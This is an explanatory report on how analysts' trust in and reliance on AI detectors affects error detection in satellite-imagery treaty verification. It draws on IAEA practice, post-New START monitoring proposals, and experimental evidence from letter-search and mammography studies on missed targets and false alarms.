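# How analysts' trust in AI satellite-image analysis affects error detection in treaty verification

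## What treaty verification asks of imagery analysts and where AI enters

Verification means judging whether a state keeps to an agreement. A government that limits its nuclear weapons, or promises never to build any, wants some assurance that other governments are doing the same. Inspectors provide part of that assurance by visiting sites, and satellites have provided another part since the first arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a 1972 speech, reproduced in lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, CIA director Richard Helms called the reconnaissance satellite "the primary means of verification for SALT" (the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks).

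Imagery analysts interpret the satellite images used in treaty verification. Governments, international bodies and research groups are developing AI software to help them by marking objects and changes in an image. The software makes errors, and an analyst who has come to rely on it may miss them. Most of the evidence on how often people miss such errors comes from simulated tasks, online volunteers and other fields such as medical imaging. How far this evidence applies to treaty analysts depends on the work they do.

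### Finding, watching and counting

Imagery analysts sometimes have to search for things that a state has not announced. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how, in 2021, researchers using public information found 320 new missile silos in China, which had kept an arsenal of a couple of hundred nuclear weapons for decades. Silos are fairly easy to find. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, according to *Inspections without Inspectors*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) report (Morić and Korda, 2025), and silo designs differ little between countries. Even so, the analyst does not know in advance where the silos are, or whether there are any.

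Watching a known site is a different job. For Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, analysts followed selected nuclear test sites, including North Korea's Punggye-ri, in commercial satellite images from July 2023 to March 2024. They knew the sites and had older images of them. But sites change all the time for ordinary reasons, so it is hard to tell whether a new road or a cleared slope means a test or maintenance.

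Analysts also have to count weapons and identify their types, because an arms control treaty may cap missile launchers, submarines' launch tubes and heavy bombers. A nuclear-capable B-52 differs from a conventional one by a fin about 30 centimetres long on each side of the fuselage. Morić and Korda point out that this length is a single pixel in the sharpest imagery that most commercial companies sell. They also reproduce a commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open and five bumps visible inside. The bumps could be missile canisters or protective water seals, and they leave the question open. Analysts face this kind of ambiguity even without AI, and a confident-looking AI-drawn box around the bumps would not remove it.

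### One image, from purchase to judgement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest international system of this kind. Its safeguards are measures to check that nuclear material and facilities stay in peaceful use. Suppose the agency wants to know what is happening at a state's declared research reactor.

Someone at the agency first chooses a place, a date and a type of sensor, then buys an image from a company's archive or orders a new satellite pass. Optical images resemble photographs and need daylight and clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, but its images look much less like photographs.

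An analyst then compares the new image with older ones and with the state's declarations. States that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the agency's access, supply a map of each site and a description of its buildings. If the image shows a building that isn't on the map, the analyst writes an assessment of what it might be, with some statement of confidence. Colleagues who evaluate the state as a whole consider that assessment alongside inspectors' findings, sample results and camera records. The agency may ask the state for an explanation or send inspectors. A matter reaches the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that can find a country in non-compliance, only when it is serious and stays unresolved.

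An analyst's report passes through many people before it contributes to a compliance judgement, which protects fairly well against false alarms. If the analyst wrongly reports a building as suspicious, several others have the chance to find out that it is something harmless, such as a canteen. But if the analyst overlooks a suspicious building, they have no report to correct, and the agency has to learn of the building from another source.

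Verification of bilateral treaties has worked more loosely. Morić and Korda observe that on-site inspections rarely uncover direct violations, and that a state's refusal to cooperate or clarify is a better sign of non-compliance. They describe verification as a search for inconsistencies that build up over a long period. A single image seldom settles whether a state is complying, but it can prompt a question that the state then answers or refuses to answer.

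The volume of this work is smaller than talk of a data flood suggests. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to figures from the opening of its November 2026 safeguards symposium (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). That year it also carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. The images average about eight a day, or 15 per state, though the agency surely does not spread them evenly.

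Eight images a day is more work than the number suggests, because one image can cover a large industrial site and needs to be compared with many others. More importantly, the figure counts only the images the agency chose to buy, and commercial satellites photograph far more of the Earth. University of Duisburg-Essen's *Too much information, too little IAEA* notes that the agency cannot monitor everything, and cites an IAEA estimate that nuclear power capacity will grow by a factor of 2.5. AI could therefore save time on images that analysts already have and also examine images that nobody would otherwise look at. For those unexamined images, there is no human reading to compare with the software's.

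### After New START

Remote monitoring has become more important between the United States and Russia because they have lost the on-site inspections that New START provided for. The treaty, the last one limiting their long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again. It had provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia had already suspended its participation in February 2023.

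The US State Department nevertheless concluded in January 2025, with high confidence, that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The assessment shows that American officials felt able to judge from a distance, using secret sources as well as satellites. But if Russia stayed within the limits, there was no large violation to find, so the assessment didn't test whether they could find one. Morić and Korda therefore go a little too far when they take it as evidence that remote monitoring could detect significant violations without inspectors.

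Morić and Korda propose making satellite monitoring easier through "cooperative technical means", in which the parties actively help each other to monitor from afar. Under Cold War treaties, each side relied on its own intelligence collection, known as "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's. Under the proposal, a country might open a chosen silo door while the other side's satellite passes over. It might also paint codes on its bombers that are readable from orbit, or lay metal chains across the road to a warhead store, so that a passing truck shifts them and leaves a pattern that radar can detect.

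This scheme uses AI mainly for two tasks. At air bases, an algorithm would detect, classify and count the nuclear bombers in radar images taken in any weather. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a high-resolution optical satellite to the base, and remote inspectors would read the codes on the aircraft and compare them with the declared locations. At warhead stores, algorithms would analyse small ground disturbances between radar passes and alert inspectors to any anomalies.

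Both arrangements prompt people to check what the software flags, which helps them catch false alarms. An inspector who looks at the close-up of a supposed bomber and sees a transport aircraft knows that the algorithm was wrong. But if the algorithm overlooks a bomber, inspectors get no close-up of it unless they also examine the rest of the base, and if a truck raises no alert, they have nothing on the screen to check. Morić and Korda concede that their regime would at first have a lower chance of detecting non-compliance than one with inspections. Part of that shortfall would depend on what inspectors do when the software flags nothing.

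### What is in use, on trial and proposed

AI does less of this work today than the literature may suggest. The IAEA routinely buys commercial imagery, and people interpret it. Morić and Korda report that the agency also now uses series of radar images to find undisclosed activity at nuclear facilities. The method compares the phase of the returning signal, which is sensitive to tiny changes in distance, from one pass to the next. The signals match where the ground has lain undisturbed but not where vehicles have driven. This is automated signal processing, and Morić and Korda do not describe it as AI. When they discuss AI at air bases and warhead stores, they describe what it could or would do.

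In the paper's own trial, an algorithm detected and classified aeroplanes and helicopters in radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base taken in 2020. This illustrates that the step is technically possible at one base. The trial did not test analysts, so it does not show how many of the algorithm's errors a person would notice.

Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States are developing a tool to speed up the review of the IAEA's surveillance images. They say the growing volume of surveillance data is straining the agency. The tool uses multimodal foundation models, which are large AI models that handle both images and text and can be used for many tasks. The surveillance images come from fixed cameras, which show the same view every day. Satellite images of a site vary in angle, season, shadow and cloud, so a tool that works well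 on camera images may do worse on satellite images.

General-purpose models also had trouble with counting, which matters for treaty verification. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 listed counting the objects in an image among the seemingly simple tasks that leading general-purpose systems struggled with (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). These systems improve quickly, so the finding may not hold for long, and it does not apply directly to software trained only to find aircraft.

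National intelligence services mostly keep secret which AI tools they use on their own images. In the public examples covered here, using AI to count treaty-limited weapons in satellite images is still a proposal, supported by a demonstration.

Sara Al-Sayed, an engineer and Kendall Fellow at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, studies the use of AI satellite-image analysis in arms control verification. Her study "Machine-Learning/Artificial-Intelligence–facilitated satellite imagery analysis for trustworthy arms control verification" appeared in 2026 in the German journal *Zeitschrift für Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*. One of her research questions is how bias in training data might influence the interpretation of data on strategic weapons (Union of Concerned Scientists' profile page, *Sara Al-Sayed*). For example, public pictures of some missile launchers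 are scarce, and a model trained on one country's launchers on open concrete may do badly with another's under trees. An analyst would need to know that before deciding how much to rely on the model. The organisation also scheduled a public event on the subject for 26 October 2026, *Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026).

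### What a detector produces

A detector is an AI model that searches an image for a particular kind of object or change. Engineers train it on images in which people have outlined the targets. It then lists candidate places in a new image, each with a label such as "bomber" and a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the place more closely resembles the training examples, but the score is not necessarily the probability that a bomber is there.

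The analyst does not normally see the whole list. Somebody has set a detection threshold, and the software places a mark, typically a box, only on candidates that score above it. An image without any marks is unmarked. For each place in an image there are then four possible outcomes:

| | Detector places a mark | Detector places no mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A target is there** | Correct mark | Miss |
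| **No target is there** | False alarm | Correct absence of a mark |

Lowering the detector's threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold removes both kinds of error unless the detector's scores perfectly separate targets from everything else.

The distinction matters for counting because misses and false alarms can cancel out. In an invented example, 20 bombers stand on an airfield, and the detector marks 18 of them along with two large transport aircraft. Its count of 20 bombers is correct despite two misses and two false alarms. An analyst who compares only the total with the state's declaration will see no discrepancy. Checking each aircraft would reveal the false alarms and, with more effort, the misses.

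Correct absences, the bottom right cell of the table, are hard to count. An airfield has an endless number of spots where no bomber stands, so a detector could claim millions of correct absences on a single image. Researchers avoid this problem by counting whole images, parking stands, or false alarms per square kilometre. Two studies can therefore report very different false alarm rates for the same software, and a rate means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted.

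### What errors cost

The harm from a miss depends on what the undetected thing can do before someone finds it by other means. Missing one bomber on one day does little harm. Morić and Korda argue more generally that small deceptions may go undetected, but that large ones need so much hidden infrastructure that repeated observation makes them increasingly hard to conceal.

The argument is persuasive for violations that last, provided that one look can catch what another missed. It is weaker for brief events. Loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, according to a Sandia National Laboratories estimate that the two authors cite, so the next day's picture may show only a closed lid. The argument is also weaker if the detector's failures repeat. A human analyst who overlooks a launcher on Monday may well notice it on Thursday, but a detector that never learned to recognise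 launchers under camouflage nets can miss them on every pass. A hundred images in which it marks nothing are then little more evidence than one. The problem is worse when a state tries to cause such failures through deception.

At first, a false alarm takes up only some minutes of an analyst's time. If the analyst doesn't dismiss the mark, the next steps are a follow-up image, a request for an explanation and perhaps an inspection. Under cooperative technical means, each side could demand only a limited number of remote inspections a year, so a false alarm might use up one that the inspecting side needed elsewhere. A false public accusation would do much more harm.

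In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection to settle the question was also an opportunity for espionage. The negotiations failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty still allowed underground tests. The article interprets both inspection numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than the results of technical calculation.

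*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that states need transparency to be assured of compliance, but the information that provides it also has adverse uses, so technology that improves monitoring does not always make an agreement easier to reach. A detector that raises many false alarms could worsen this problem, since each extra inquiry is a request for a state to reveal more. Whoever sets the detector's threshold is also deciding how many innocent sites to query and how many violations to risk missing.

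### Trust and reliance

Once a detector has marked an image, the outcome depends on what the analyst does with the marks. Trust is the analyst's expectation that the detector will be right, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a mark without zooming in or moving on from an unmarked image after two seconds.

Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. An analyst who thinks poorly of a detector may still accept its output at the end of a long shift with 40 images waiting, and one who thinks highly of it may still examine every part of an image because the office requires it. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do, so a rise in trust scores does not by itself show any change in the errors that people catch. Verification depends on what analysts do, so trust matters insofar as it changes their behaviour.

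The aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the detector's reliability for the specific object and conditions. Much of the difficulty is that the same software may deserve a good deal of trust for bombers on a dry runway and very little for launchers in snow. An overall accuracy figure does not show this difference.

Overreliance is accepting the detector's output when a check would have shown it to be wrong. If the image is too blurred for anyone to tell a canister from a water seal, an analyst who accepts the wrong label has made an error, but this error is not overreliance because closer attention to that image would not have prevented it. Analysts can also make the opposite error and dismiss a correct mark because they have seen too many false alarms.

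Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output while discounting, or not looking for, evidence against it. It is one cause of overreliance, and lack of time is another. Anadolu's *81 years after first atomic test, AI increases nuclear risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute named automation bias as a major concern in nuclear crises, where officials might act on a machine's assessment within minutes. Treaty analysts usually have days or weeks, which should help them, but only if they use the time to re-examine the images.

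Requiring a human to approve every finding does not guarantee that errors are caught. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The study was motivated by a concern that a "human in the loop" of nuclear command may be necessary but insufficient, because new technology can corrupt the information on which that human decides. They add that people who overuse AI tools may lose the skills that the tools replace. They collected expert opinion about weapons command and did not test anyone's performance. The concern about skill also applies to imagery, however, because an analyst can find a launcher that the detector missed only by searching the unmarked areas without its help.

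## Checking the AI's marks and finding what it missed

People are much better at checking a detector's marks than at finding the targets it left unmarked. The most carefully controlled evidence comes from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had internet users search pictures for the letter T while simulated AI marks helped or misled them.

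*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) used letters, which look very different from missile silos, but the researchers intended the work to apply to safeguards. They presented it at a safeguards conference and linked it to the IAEA's interest in using deep learning, the technique behind most current detectors, to review surveillance data and monitor open sources.

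### A letter search with simulated marks

Each picture showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The target was a T with its crossbar exactly in the centre. The other letters had off-centre crossbars, which made them look more like an L. Letters could point in any of four directions, and some barely stood out from the background. Participants clicked "Target Present" or "Target Absent" and did not learn whether they were right. Everyone saw 120 pictures, 72 of which contained a T.

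The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them two dollars each. Some clicked at random, so the researchers dropped anyone who failed three or more of ten attention checks or who scored below 60%, the score a person could get by answering "present" every time. In Experiment 1 this left 37 people, who worked without any marks. They judged 80% of the pictures correctly and found about 74% of the Ts.

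Experiment 2 added the marks as blue boxes. Participants read that a machine learning algorithm had drawn the boxes to help them and might sometimes be wrong. In fact, the researchers had placed every box themselves. They analysed data from 208 people in six groups, each with a "detector" that was right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the pictures. The errors were split equally among three kinds: a box around an L in a picture without a T, a T in a picture without a box, and a box around an L in a picture that had a T elsewhere.

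A real detector tends to fail on unusual images, such as those in which the target is faint. If people then overlook the same target, researchers can't tell whether the lack of a mark misled them or the target was just hard to see. The Sandia team avoided this problem by simulating the detector and putting Ts of the same shade in the same positions across conditions, so the Ts the detector missed were no fainter than the ones it marked. But the results don't show how people cope with real detectors' errors, which may be harder to spot.

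### More targets found, except where the detector failed

| Detector right on | Pictures people judged correctly | False alarms people caught | Unmarked targets people found | Errors of each kind, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 80% | – | 74% of all targets | – |
| 50% of pictures | 87% | nearly all | under 70% | 20 |
| 60% | 88% | nearly all | under 70% | 16 |
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% | 12 |
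| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% | 8 |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% | 4 |
| 95% | 97% | fewer than at 50% | under 70% | 2 |

The second column shows that even a detector that was wrong on half the pictures raised people's scores from 80% to 87%, and each more accurate detector raised them further. People also found more targets. With the detector that was right 80% of the time, 56 of the 72 Ts had a correct box, and people accepted nearly all of those. They also found two-thirds of the eight Ts in pictures without a box. That makes about 61 Ts, even without counting the pictures where the box was on the wrong letter, compared with about 53 for people without a detector.

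Less encouragingly, the fourth column shows that when the detector missed a T, its users were less likely to find it than people who had never had a detector, who found about 74% of all Ts. This is more striking because the detector users were better workers. For their experiment, Experiment 2, the researchers accepted only "masters", workers to whom Mechanical Turk gives a special qualification for consistently good work. Experiment 1, which had no detector, did not require this.

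The fall from 67% to 52% with the 90% accurate detector should be treated with more caution. Each person in that group saw only four pictures with an unmarked T and no box, and individual results varied widely. With about 35 people in a group, the 52% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so chance could account for part of the drop. Matzen and colleagues report little or no decline for misses as the detector improved, because people found them very difficult throughout. They are more confident about a decline for false alarms, since people caught significantly fewer with the 95% accurate detector than with the 50% accurate one, although each person in the 95% group saw just two pictures with a false alarm and no T.

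At the end, participants estimated how accurate their detector had been. In the group whose detector was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the pictures the detector got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly and 79% for those who underestimated it. All of them were good at checking the letter inside a box, but the overestimators did worse because they overlooked Ts elsewhere.

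This is consistent with calibrated trust, but the cause could run in either direction. People may search less because they think highly of a detector, but they will also think highly of it if they don't notice its errors. The comparison also rests on one group of about 35 people, split three ways. The researchers recorded what people did but didn't ask how much they trusted the boxes. They say the results can't show that people trusted the better detectors more, because nothing was at stake in the task.

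### One letter or ten

Checking a box meant looking at one letter, but confirming that an unmarked picture contained no T meant looking at all ten. With the 90% accurate detector, each person saw 72 boxes, eight of them wrong, and 48 pictures without a box, four of which contained a T. Checking every box therefore required looking at 72 letters, or nine for every wrong box, while searching every unmarked picture required looking at up to 480, or 120 for every missed T.

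Research on other kinds of images describes the same imbalance. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), which deals with mistakes in the data used to train pedestrian detectors, describes wrong boxes as comparatively easy to identify, since a person only has to see whether the box contains a pedestrian. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests detectors that look for missing people in aerial images, applies the point to human oversight: "Keeping a human in the loop works when errors are visible." When the detector fails to mark a person, the operator can't see the error. *AegisBench* measured only the detectors, so it did not test this claim about operators. It recommends telling operators in which conditions a detector finds almost nobody, and using another main search method in those conditions.

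The imbalance is much greater in a satellite image. A scene 10 kilometres square contains 10,000 patches of one hectare, and a mark on a bomber covers about one of them. Analysts can dismiss farmland quickly, because a bomber needs a runway and a parking stand. They can rule out less of the scene when they look for a mobile launcher, which might be under any group of trees beside a road. An analyst may also have days to study an image, while a Mechanical Turk worker spent a few seconds. The extra time makes a full search possible, but it still takes much more work than checking the marks.

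### Changing the mix of errors

Real detectors rarely make misses and false alarms in equal numbers. In Experiment 3, the Sandia team therefore varied the mix. They analysed 587 people in 18 groups of about 30, with detectors that were right on 70%, 80% or 90% of the pictures. In some groups every error was a false alarm or every error was a miss, and in others the detector made both. (In three of the 18 groups, every error was a box on the wrong letter while a T stood elsewhere in the picture. The table leaves these groups out.)

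| Errors the detector made | False alarms caught, with a 70% / 80% / 90% accurate detector | Unmarked targets found, with a 70% / 80% / 90% accurate detector |
|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 78% / 74% / 64% | – |
| Two-thirds false alarms | 58% / 73% / 89% | 44% / 33% / 44% |
| Half and half | 66% / 58% / 62% | 41% / 30% / 36% |
| One-third false alarms | 69% / 71% / 50% | 46% / 39% / 26% |
| All misses | – | 48% / 43% / 37% |

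The two kinds of error differed consistently, with every figure for false alarms at 50% or higher and every figure for unmarked targets below 50%. Even when the detector's only errors were misses, so that people could have learned to ignore the boxes and search the other pictures, they found fewer than half of the Ts it missed.

The effect of detector accuracy replicated only in part. When the detector made only one kind of error, people caught fewer errors on average as it became more accurate, but the differences were not statistically significant. When it made both kinds, the result depended on which kind was more common. If most errors were misses, people found significantly fewer of the misses with the 90% accurate detector than with the 70% accurate one, as the researchers had expected. If most were false alarms, people caught significantly more of the false alarms with the more accurate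 detector, 89% compared with 58%.

Matzen and colleagues suggest that easily noticed false alarms kept people alert when errors were otherwise rare. This matters for where to set a detector's threshold, but the evidence is thin. The groups were small, and some members had stopped checking. Among people whose detector made only false alarms, five in the 70% group and 11 in the 90% group accepted all or nearly all of them, while most of the others got most or all of them right. If chance put a few more people who had stopped checking in one group than in another, that group's average would shift by ten points or more.

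Response times support the idea that these people weren't looking. Participants who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected one, and the gap widened as the detector became more accurate. But people spent about as long on unmarked pictures where they overlooked a T as on those where they found it, so on average they seem to have searched and failed. An office could therefore probably spot an analyst who rushes through the marks, but it can't tell from working speed alone whether an analyst has overlooked a launcher that the detector missed.

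Participants also differed in quality between the experiments. There weren't enough masters on Mechanical Turk for Experiment 3, so the researchers took other workers, who accepted the boxes more readily. In Experiment 4, non-masters saw the same pictures as in Experiment 2 and, with neutral instructions, found only 20% to 30% of the Ts in unmarked pictures, whereas the masters had found 52% to 67%. Because two groups from the same website can differ this much, none of these percentages is a usable estimate for professional analysts, who have training, colleagues and a reason to care. However, the difference in effort between checking a mark and searching an image comes from the task, so analysts face it too.

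### Rare targets and rare errors

The prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes how Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having participants search for tools in grey displays of overlapping, see-through objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% of displays did. They missed 16% when 10% of displays contained a tool, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022).

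Researchers have since found the effect with many kinds of images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists letters, baggage scans, driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn.

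The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Giving up early can't fully explain the misses. Kunar and colleagues mention experiments in which people still missed rare targets more often, even when researchers told them to slow down or made them wait before answering. In *No stone unturned*, published in April 2026, participants rotated virtual cubes to look for a T on the sides. They missed Ts more often when these were rare, yet they spent no less time on the cubes without one.

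Studies of radiologists suggest that both unfinished searches and failures to recognise a target are common. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search* cites research in which radiologists inspected only about half of an image before deciding it showed no lesion. It also gives an estimate that 24% to 36% of the lesions missed in mammograms were in areas the radiologist had not searched. If that is right, most of the missed lesions were in areas the radiologist had searched.

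Clinical evidence for the prevalence effect is more mixed than the laboratory evidence. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with known cancers to the normal work of a screening service over six months. The readers missed about 30% of these cancers, more than they missed when cancers were common. But Gur and colleagues varied how often chest abnormalities appeared and found little effect on readers' performance. Kunar and colleagues, who describe both studies, explain that there are so few because a clinic doesn't know it has missed a cancer until the patient develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, up to three years later. A treaty body gets even less feedback, because no routine second examination will reveal a building that its analysts overlooked.

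The Sandia experiments tested only part of this problem, because targets were common and only the detector's errors became rare. Each person in Experiment 2 saw 48 unmarked pictures. One in four of these contained a T with the 70% accurate detector, and one in 24 with the 95% accurate detector. Missed targets are much rarer in treaty analysts' work. Suppose that 20 images out of 10,000 show a prohibited launcher and the detector marks 18 of them. The two it missed are then among nearly 10,000 unmarked images, or about one in 5,000. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below one in a hundred, the lowest rate in Wolfe's experiment. Nothing in these studies suggests that people do better as targets become rarer.

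A very good detector's rare errors may also be harder to recognise. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested how well people notice when commercial software has wrongly matched two faces. Even untrained reviewers caught some errors. With stricter settings the software made fewer errors, but people found the remaining ones harder to detect, presumably because the software now wrongly matched only very similar faces. They also caught more errors from some programs than from others of similar accuracy. The Sandia team deliberately matched its pictures to exclude such differences in difficulty. With a real detector, the greater difficulty would add to the effect of rarity, at least for false alarms, the type of error the face study examined.

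### Missed cancers in computer-aided mammography

Breast screening is the well-studied task most similar to this work. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a reader decides whether the woman needs further tests. Cancers are rare, and a missed one can do great harm.

Kunar asked 20 students without medical training to search 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer. A simulated CAD system marked 60 of the cancers correctly. For another 20 it put the mark in the wrong place, and it left the last 20 mammograms unmarked. When marks appeared from the start, the students missed the fewest cancers where the mark was correct and the most where there was no mark. Misplaced marks came in between, but a student who answered "cancer" because of a misplaced mark counted as right, so the true result for these was probably worse. (Sandia's pictures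 with a box on the wrong letter have the same weakness.)

In an earlier set of experiments, Kunar and colleagues had proposed that people come to rely too much on CAD and so miss visible cancers that it doesn't mark. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) summarises that work, reporting that people whose CAD system failed missed more cancers than people who never had one. This matches the Sandia result, which came from different images and participants. These searches were artificial, though, because Kunar pasted pictures of just four cancers into healthy mammograms and showed the students beforehand what to look for. The students mainly had to notice a familiar object, but recognising an unfamiliar one is often the harder part of an imagery analyst's job.

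A 2020 experiment by Drew, Guthrie and Reback links CAD errors to the prevalence effect. As Kunar describes it, people searched for a T among Ls with simulated CAD marks, and wrong marks did more harm when Ts were rare than when they were common. Treaty analysts would usually be looking for rare targets, so tests in which half the images contain a target may understate the harm from a detector's errors.

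*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) found a similar pattern among professionals. Twenty film readers from British screening centres judged 60 sets of mammograms with the output of a real CAD system. Thirty sets contained a cancer, and the researchers had chosen them so that CAD failed on 20, marking either nothing or only healthy tissue. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To check whether the cases were simply too hard, the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without CAD. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for those CAD had failed to mark.

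The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the surprising result of the first, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. Differences between the groups might therefore explain some of the gap. Qualifications don't obviously explain it, since the group with CAD had a higher proportion of radiologists (12 of 20 readers, against six of 19 in the group without it).

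All the readers in the CAD group had used the same software in a previous trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and the researchers had tried to keep the readers from noticing the change. Similarly, treaty analysts who learn to rely on a detector at desert air bases could keep the same habits when they use it on snow-covered ones. If it missed more there, the lack of marks would not show them that it was doing so.

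AI can still help radiologists. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, a study published in October 2026, radiologists revised their reports after seeing an AI system's interpretation and added lesions they had overlooked. They most often added calcifications, the smallest kind, about one for every 41 breasts. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their score for distinguishing women with cancer from women without it rose from 83.0 to between 84.0 and 88.4, depending on how they used the AI.

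Medical studies also suggest that false alarms can be hard to catch. A doctor who looks at a marked blood vessel may still be unsure whether it has an aneurysm, a weak spot that bulges, whereas anyone who looks inside a marked box can tell a T from an L. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers reported no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only seven of 30 with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which a supposed AI system suggested a category of suspicion for each mammogram. Radiologists at every level of experience did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The Sandia researchers met the same difficulty when they replaced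 the letters with pictures of cooling towers. Gastelum and colleagues report that false alarms then did harm, though they had not with Ts and Ls at the same detector accuracy. If the five bumps in the submarine's open hatches were water seals, a mark on them would also be a false alarm that is hard to catch.

People sometimes correct an AI's errors more readily than another person's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, from January 2026, a second reader made the final decision after either a human or an AI system had given a first opinion. The odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final decisions were still less accurate with the AI (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human first reader), because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers at the threshold the researchers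 chose. The second readers in this study had an opinion to accept or overturn for every woman, including those the AI had judged healthy, whereas an analyst who looks only at a detector's marks makes no such decision about an unmarked image.

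## Deciding which images analysts see and how many false alarms to accept

Before analysts start using a detector, their office decides which images they will see. Under overlay review, they see every image, with the detector's marks on it. Under triage review, they see only the images the detector selects, and nobody looks at the rest. The office also sets the detection threshold, which determines how many false alarms analysts must dismiss for each target the detector finds.

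### Every image or only the selected ones

A target can get into an analyst's report in two ways. Either the detector marks it and the analyst accepts the mark, or the detector leaves it unmarked and the analyst finds it anyway. Let *s* be the share of targets the detector marks, *a* the share of correct marks the analyst accepts, and *u* the share of unmarked targets the analyst finds. Together they find

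*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

The Sandia letter search gives rough values. Suppose the detector marks 90% of the targets, so *s* is 0.90. The simulated detector that was right on 90% of the pictures came close to this, putting a correct box on 64 of the 72 Ts. Its users found 52% of the Ts in pictures without a box, so *u* is 0.52. The value of *a*, 0.99, is an assumption with some support. Matzen and colleagues report that even people whose detector was right only half the time answered correctly on 98.8% of the pictures where it was right.

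Under overlay review, the analyst and detector find about 94% of the targets (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.52). Under triage review, the analyst never sees the unmarked images, so *u* is zero and they find about 89%. People without a detector found 74%. These percentages come from a letter-search task and only illustrate how the formula works.

Triage review finds about five fewer targets in a hundred than overlay review, which seems a small loss given that analysts can skip most of the images. It also finds many more than unaided search, even though the 74% for unaided search assumes that analysts look at every image. If an office only has time for a tenth of its images and picks them at random, its analysts will find about 7% of the targets without a detector. Real offices choose images more carefully, but the comparison shows why triage review is attractive for huge archives that nobody would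 otherwise open. It is harder to justify for the eight or so images a day that the IAEA selects and pays for, because the agency presumably wants a person to look at them.

Setting *u* to zero slightly underestimates triage review. If a site has two launchers and the detector marks only one, the analyst who opens the image may notice the other. This doesn't help when the detector misses a launcher that stands alone.

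### When the analyst would do better without the detector

A detector that marks 90% of targets overall may still do badly on one kind of object. The analyst's habits come from the whole workload, so suppose that *u* stays at 0.52 whatever the object is. The aided analyst then matches the unaided one when

*s* × 0.99 + (1 − *s*) × 0.52 = 0.74

which gives *s* = 0.22 / 0.47, or about 47%. If the detector marks a particular kind of object less often than this, the analyst would find more of those objects without it. Under triage review the break-even point is much higher, at about 75%.

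| Share of this kind of object the detector marks | Found under overlay review | Found under triage review | Found without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 89% | 74% |
| 75% | 87% | 74% | 74% |
| 47% | 74% | 47% | 74% |
| 20% | 61% | 20% | 74% |
| 0% | 52% | 0% | 74% |

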